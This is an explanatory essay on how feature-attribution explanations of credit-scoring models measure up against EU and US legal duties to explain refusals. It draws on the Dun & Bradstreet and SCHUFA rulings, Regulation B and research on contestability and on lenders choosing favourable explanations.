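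*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) proposes that researchers test separately whether an explanation is technically correct and whether its delivery works for people. A new way of computing a familiar kind of explanation would need only technical tests, while a new kind of explanation would also need tests with users. Separate tests would prevent the common mistake of blaming an accurate score for a bad workflow or crediting an inaccurate one because users liked it. They would not have caught the problem with the health-care software, though, because an explanation of that software could have been both correct and easy to understand.

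Social explanations may give an individual nothing to act on, and Ehsan and Riedl judge explanations by what people can do with them. An applicant can't change the lender's budget or how society distributes wealth. Social explanations are also harder to test, and a broad claim about social structure can sometimes fit almost any result. Someone with access to a model can change an input and see whether the output changes, but can't rerun a country's history with equal access to doctors.

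Such explanations can be tested when they make specific predictions. If unequal access to care had distorted the health-care scores, Black patients should have cost less than equally ill white patients, and the hospital's records showed that they did. Those records could not establish how much of the gap came from poverty, distance, distrust of doctors or how doctors treated their patients. The hospital would need to know that to improve access to care, but it could change what the software predicted without knowing it.

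## What courts and regulators ask of an explanation

In the European Union, someone refused credit by software can usually demand an explanation good enough to help them challenge the refusal. An American lender has to tell a refused applicant its main reasons, at least on request. Neither rule prescribes feature attribution, so lenders have to judge whether a chart of attribution scores is enough.

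### A phone contract for €10 a month

The main European right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. A firm may make them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

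Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it did.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer known in the judgment as CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had rated her as not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. D&B had told CK that certain social and demographic data had received equal weight, which the court found insufficient. D&B gave her no further information, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

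CK challenged the council in Vienna's administrative court. The court noticed that the information D&B had sent her, including a score, indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had apparently reached the opposite result. The court's expert thought D&B should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check D&B's answer.

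The CJEU held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A firm has to explain its model even if the model is complicated. The court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. If the real assessment differed from the one D&B described to CK, D&B has to explain the difference too.

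The table compares the court's requirements with a chart like the loan applicant's.

| What the person should learn | What the chart supplies |
|---|---|
| Which of their data the decision used | A bar for each input, though a feature the model uses can score zero, and under the conditional rule an unused one can score above zero |
| The procedure and principles actually applied | A comparison between this output and an average, without the cut-off |
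| All this in a concise and intelligible form | Six numbers, which even data scientists often misread |

The court also suggested a simpler explanation. For a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient for the lender to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could write to the applicant: "We estimated a 24 per cent risk of default, and we refuse at 20 per cent. We would have approved a loan of less than £11,000." Both sentences are exactly true of the model, and the lender can confirm the second by running it. The chart gives the same information only to a reader who knows the cut-off and that the model is a weighted sum.

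An attribution would still have been better than what CK received. If its scores had to add up to her actual result, D&B could not have used them to describe a good rating when the real one was bad. But wrong scores can have the right total, so this requirement would have caught only the crudest errors.

The CJEU held that a firm claiming trade secrets, as D&B did, has no general right to refuse access. The firm must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

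### Who has to explain

A lender that buys scores from another company may not know how that company calculates them. The CJEU (2023) had already dealt with this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the banks made the decisions.

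The German court had found that a low credit score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, because the agency could reply that it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't have the information.

The ruling gives applicants a way to question the score, but the agency may not know the bank's cut-off or what else the bank considered. Conversely, the loan applicant's chart shows a bar of 3 points for the credit score of 620, but not how that score was calculated. The score probably came from another company's model.

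The GDPR right is also weaker if loan officers exercise real judgment, because the decision may then no longer be automated. The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies through national laws from 20 November 2026, gives applicants rights whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Applicants can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, and a review of the decision.

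Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers high-risk systems, including most credit scoring of individuals, but only where other EU law does not already provide it. A 2026 amendment delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so for now a refused borrower can rely more firmly on the GDPR and the credit directive. An attribution could supply at most part of what Article 86 requires, because it describes how a model treated its inputs but not whether an officer read the output or could have overruled it.

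### American reasons and a new framework for examiners

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons and to be specific. A lender can't say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

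The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained in two circulars from 2022 and 2023 that these duties apply to lenders using complex algorithms, and that a lender can't tick a ready-made reason on the sample form if it isn't the real one. Lenders would still have to give specific reasons if the bureau withdrew the circulars, because they interpret the regulation and create no new duties.

In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI. The title is the term the OCC now uses for AI. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions and tells examiners to match their scrutiny to the importance of each use and not to treat AI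 as a separate category of risk.

The framework sets no expectations for banks, but it may still influence them because banks usually follow such guidance closely even though it is not legally binding (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*). Earlier in the year, the OCC (2026) had withdrawn its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and planned, with the other federal banking agencies, to request information on banks' use of AI.

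Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, objected to the framework in late November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), its main complaint is that the framework does not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also thinks the framework should have made boards and senior managers responsible for AI risks. It had already called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models.

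The first of these demands overlaps with Regulation B, which already requires lenders to give reasons for adverse credit decisions, whatever technology they use. An examiner's framework cannot remove that duty, but it could have required examiners to check whether the reasons were accurate. Independent audits would add more, because an auditor can compare outcomes between groups, as in the Apple Card case.

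### One refusal, two lists of reasons

A lender can turn an attribution into a list of principal reasons by dropping the features that counted in the applicant's favour, ranking the rest, and describing the top few. The list depends on the reference group with which the applicant is compared. The commentary to Regulation B accepts at least two such groups: all applicants, and those who scored at or just above the minimum for approval.

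Suppose the loan applicant's lender tries both. Its barely approved borrowers have an average estimated risk of 19 per cent. They ask for large loans but have good credit scores.

| Feature | This applicant | All applicants | Attribution (points) | Barely approved | Attribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | £15,000 | £10,000 | +5 | £14,500 | +0.5 |
| Annual income | £22,000 | £30,000 | +4 | £28,000 | +3 |
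| Credit score | 620 | 680 | +3 | 690 | +3.5 |
| Credit applications in the past year | 3 | 2 | +1 | 1 | +2 |
| Years in current job | 7 | 3 | −2 | 2 | −2.5 |
| Existing debt | £1,000 | £3,000 | −1 | £4,000 | −1.5 |
| Estimated risk | 24% | 14% | +10 | 19% | +5 |

If the lender gives three reasons, comparing the applicant with all applicants yields loan amount, income and credit score. Comparing the applicant with barely approved borrowers yields credit score, income and recent credit applications. Both sets of scores are exact, and the model, the applicant and the decision are the same in both comparisons.

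The loan amount drops out of the second list, although asking for less than £11,000 would have been enough for approval. The two features at the top of that list are less useful to the applicant. Raising the credit score alone to 690 would bring the estimate to 20.5 per cent, and raising income alone to £28,000 would bring it to 21 per cent, so the lender would still refuse unless the applicant did both.

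If the lender gave four reasons, both lists would contain the same features in a different order, because only four features counted against this applicant. A model with dozens of features could produce two lists with little in common.

Putting the scores into words can introduce another error. The regulation's sample form includes the reason "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A reader would assume the model compares income with the size of the loan, so that a low income matters less for a small loan. This lender's model scores income and loan size separately and adds the results, so a low income adds the same number of points whatever the size of the loan.

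### What counts as a mistake

A list of reasons is more useful for recourse than for contestation. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the two by what the loan applicant believes. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that they would probably have defaulted and wants to change both that prospect and the decision, whereas one who contests the refusal thinks they would have repaid the loan as it was.

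They then distinguish four kinds of error, from the strongest ground for reversing a decision to the weakest:

| Their term | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid, or approved someone who would not |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one that the person's true features justify at the lender's own cut-off |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes an epistemic error about this person or someone similar |
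| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for this person or someone similar |

Every row of the table uses the lender's own standard. The table does not cover ethical objections, for example that the cut-off is too strict or that the training data reflect past discrimination.

Legal scholars have suggested that people could contest decisions by comparing explanations with common sense. For example, if an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, something seems to be wrong with the model. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if the person's intuition is correct, such a conflict can reveal an error on a similar case but cannot establish that the decision in question is wrong.

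Their counterexamples all use one small model. Each person has a single feature, x, between 0 and 1, which is also their true chance of repaying. The lender should approve everyone above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. "Nearby" means within 0.1.

A lender refuses an applicant at 0.2, and a counterfactual explanation shows that the lender would approve someone at 0.26. The refused applicant objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. The applicant is right, but the lender should have refused both, so the mistake is approving the person at 0.26.

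For a person at 0.6, LIME gives x a weight of −2, although a higher x should raise the chance of repayment. The model estimates the probability of repayment as 0.8 instead of 0.6, but it correctly approves this person and everyone nearby.

Anchors, a method from the team that developed LIME, looks for a simple condition under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. For a person with x = 0.55, the condition could be that x lies between 0.26 and 0.74. This conflicts with the correct rule that nobody below 0.5 should get a loan, and the model does wrongly approve someone at 0.49, but the person at 0.55 still deserves approval.

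LIME provides the weakest evidence of the three, because a weight with the wrong sign could come from a surrogate that fits the model poorly. The proof requires the surrogate's average squared error to be smaller than the variance of that feature's term in the surrogate. Without a measure of fit, the applicant can't tell whether the wrong sign comes from the model or from LIME. Freiesleben and colleagues don't prove a theorem about SHAP, but they reject one version of SHAP for this purpose because it depends heavily on the model's outputs for people very different from the applicant.

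They also found a conflict in a model trained on German credit data. The model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME's explanation also indicated that a larger request helped. The example illustrates such a conflict, but no sensible bank would use this model, a decision tree allowed to grow without limit. It was right about 68 per cent of the test cases, while approving everyone would have been right about 70 per cent.

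The theorems show that these conflicts don't prove a decision wrong, but evidence short of proof can still justify a review. A model that approves people when they ask to borrow slightly more is probably unreliable for other applicants requesting similar amounts. A loan officer who saw such a result would have good reason to review the refusal, even if the decision stayed the same.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

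Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse its decision. The simplest is proof of an error in the applicant's file. If a loan applicant can prove that a clerk mistyped their income, and the lender's model would approve the loan with the correct figure, the lender can't reject the argument without doubting its own model.

To use it, the applicant has to know what the file contains. The CJEU placed the right to know this under the general right of access to personal data, separate from the right to an explanation. In a chart like the loan applicant's, the error would show in the column of recorded values but not in the bars, and some charts omit that column.

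Disagreement among equally good models is another kind of evidence. Changing an arbitrary training choice, such as the random seed, can produce a model that is about as accurate overall but classifies some cases differently. Freiesleben and colleagues propose that the lender train a random sample of such models and tell the applicant how many would have approved the loan.

Suppose 70 of 100 models refuse an applicant and 30 approve. A model picked at random has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong if refusal is correct and a 70 per cent chance if approval is correct, so the chance of error is at least 30 per cent. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this bound, but it applies before the lender picks a model. Once the lender's model has refused, the bound doesn't show that this refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, because all 70 refusals are right if refusal is correct.

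The disagreement is still a reason for review, because it shows that the applicant's result depended partly on chance. But it doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, and neither does a conflict with common sense. Here, Freiesleben and colleagues hold explanations to a stricter standard than they hold their own proposal.

The remaining kind is evidence that was not included in the model's inputs. An applicant might have £20,000 in savings that the form had no field for, or a student accused of cheating might have dated drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a decision should take account of all available evidence, and prove that ideal predictions made with more information lead to no more mistakes than those made with less.

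The proof counts all mistakes equally, which suits a lender that refuses applicants at a 50 per cent risk of default. A lender that refuses them at 20 per cent is treating a default as four times as costly as turning away a good customer. If everyone has a 15 per cent risk, this lender approves them all and makes the wrong decision for 15 per cent of them. If new evidence splits them into two equal groups with risks of 5 and 25 per cent, it refuses the second group and makes the wrong decision for 40 per cent of all applicants. The result holds for this lender only if each default counts as four mistakes, in which case the new evidence reduces the total from 60 to 47.5 mistakes per 100 applicants.

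Lenders also rarely have a model that can use the extra evidence, and applicants will submit only what helps them. A loan officer has to judge how much the savings matter and whether the applicant has left out a debt. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this often becomes a negotiation.

They argue that the GDPR may already give people access to all three kinds of evidence. Their case is strongest for the applicant's own data and for the chance to submit more, because the regulation gives people rights to access their data and express their view. It is weaker for the results of the 99 other models, because the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and the lender did not apply those models.

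*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that developers have to show that a model is reliable overall, but a person who contests a decision has to find the error in it. A right to contest a loan decision will help few applicants if finding the error takes skills or information that only the lender has.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that the lender and the applicant both want a correct prediction. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers what happens when the lender's and applicant's interests conflict. Engineers debugging a model want the most informative explanation they can find, but a bank that has refused a loan has a reason to prefer one the applicant can't challenge.

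Bordt and colleagues show that the bank can influence the explanation without doing anything that looks improper. It can choose the model, the explanation method and its settings, and the reference data. In one of their examples, a classifier makes decisions about two groups of people. SHAP attributes the decision almost entirely to one feature when the reference data includes only the explained person's group, and almost entirely to the other feature when it includes both groups.

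The choice of model matters even if the lender always uses the same explanation method. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for the two models. Counterfactual explanations also leave the lender a choice. On the German credit data, each person had more than 100 counterfactuals, and fewer than half of those that reversed a boosted tree's decision also reversed a logistic regression's.

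A dishonest provider could go further, because attributions can be made to conceal what a model uses.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. The two lists of reasons show that this is right about dividing credit among features. It isn't right about statements such as "we would have approved a loan of £10,000", which don't depend on a reference. But the lender can still choose which true statements to make, and could tell the applicant about an impossible change instead of an easy one.

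They also argue that explanations become useless once an independent examiner can run the model, since the examiner could test directly for discrimination or other faults. An examiner who has to search hundreds of features might still begin with those that an attribution highlights, so "useless" is too strong. But the examiner, not the lender, should choose the method and the reference. The CJEU's ruling on trade secrets could make such tests easier, because it lets a data protection authority or a court see material that a firm wants to keep from the applicant. It does not require them to test the model.

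Applicants rarely have an examiner to help them, so regulators could also limit the lender's choices in advance. They could require every lender to use the same reference for its principal reasons, and to state the cut-off and the recorded value of each feature. The lender could then no longer produce both lists and send the one it preferred, although the rule would not make the required reference more correct than another. The lender could still choose among equally accurate models, and no one could check whether the explanations had influenced that choice unless it kept a record of the models it rejected.
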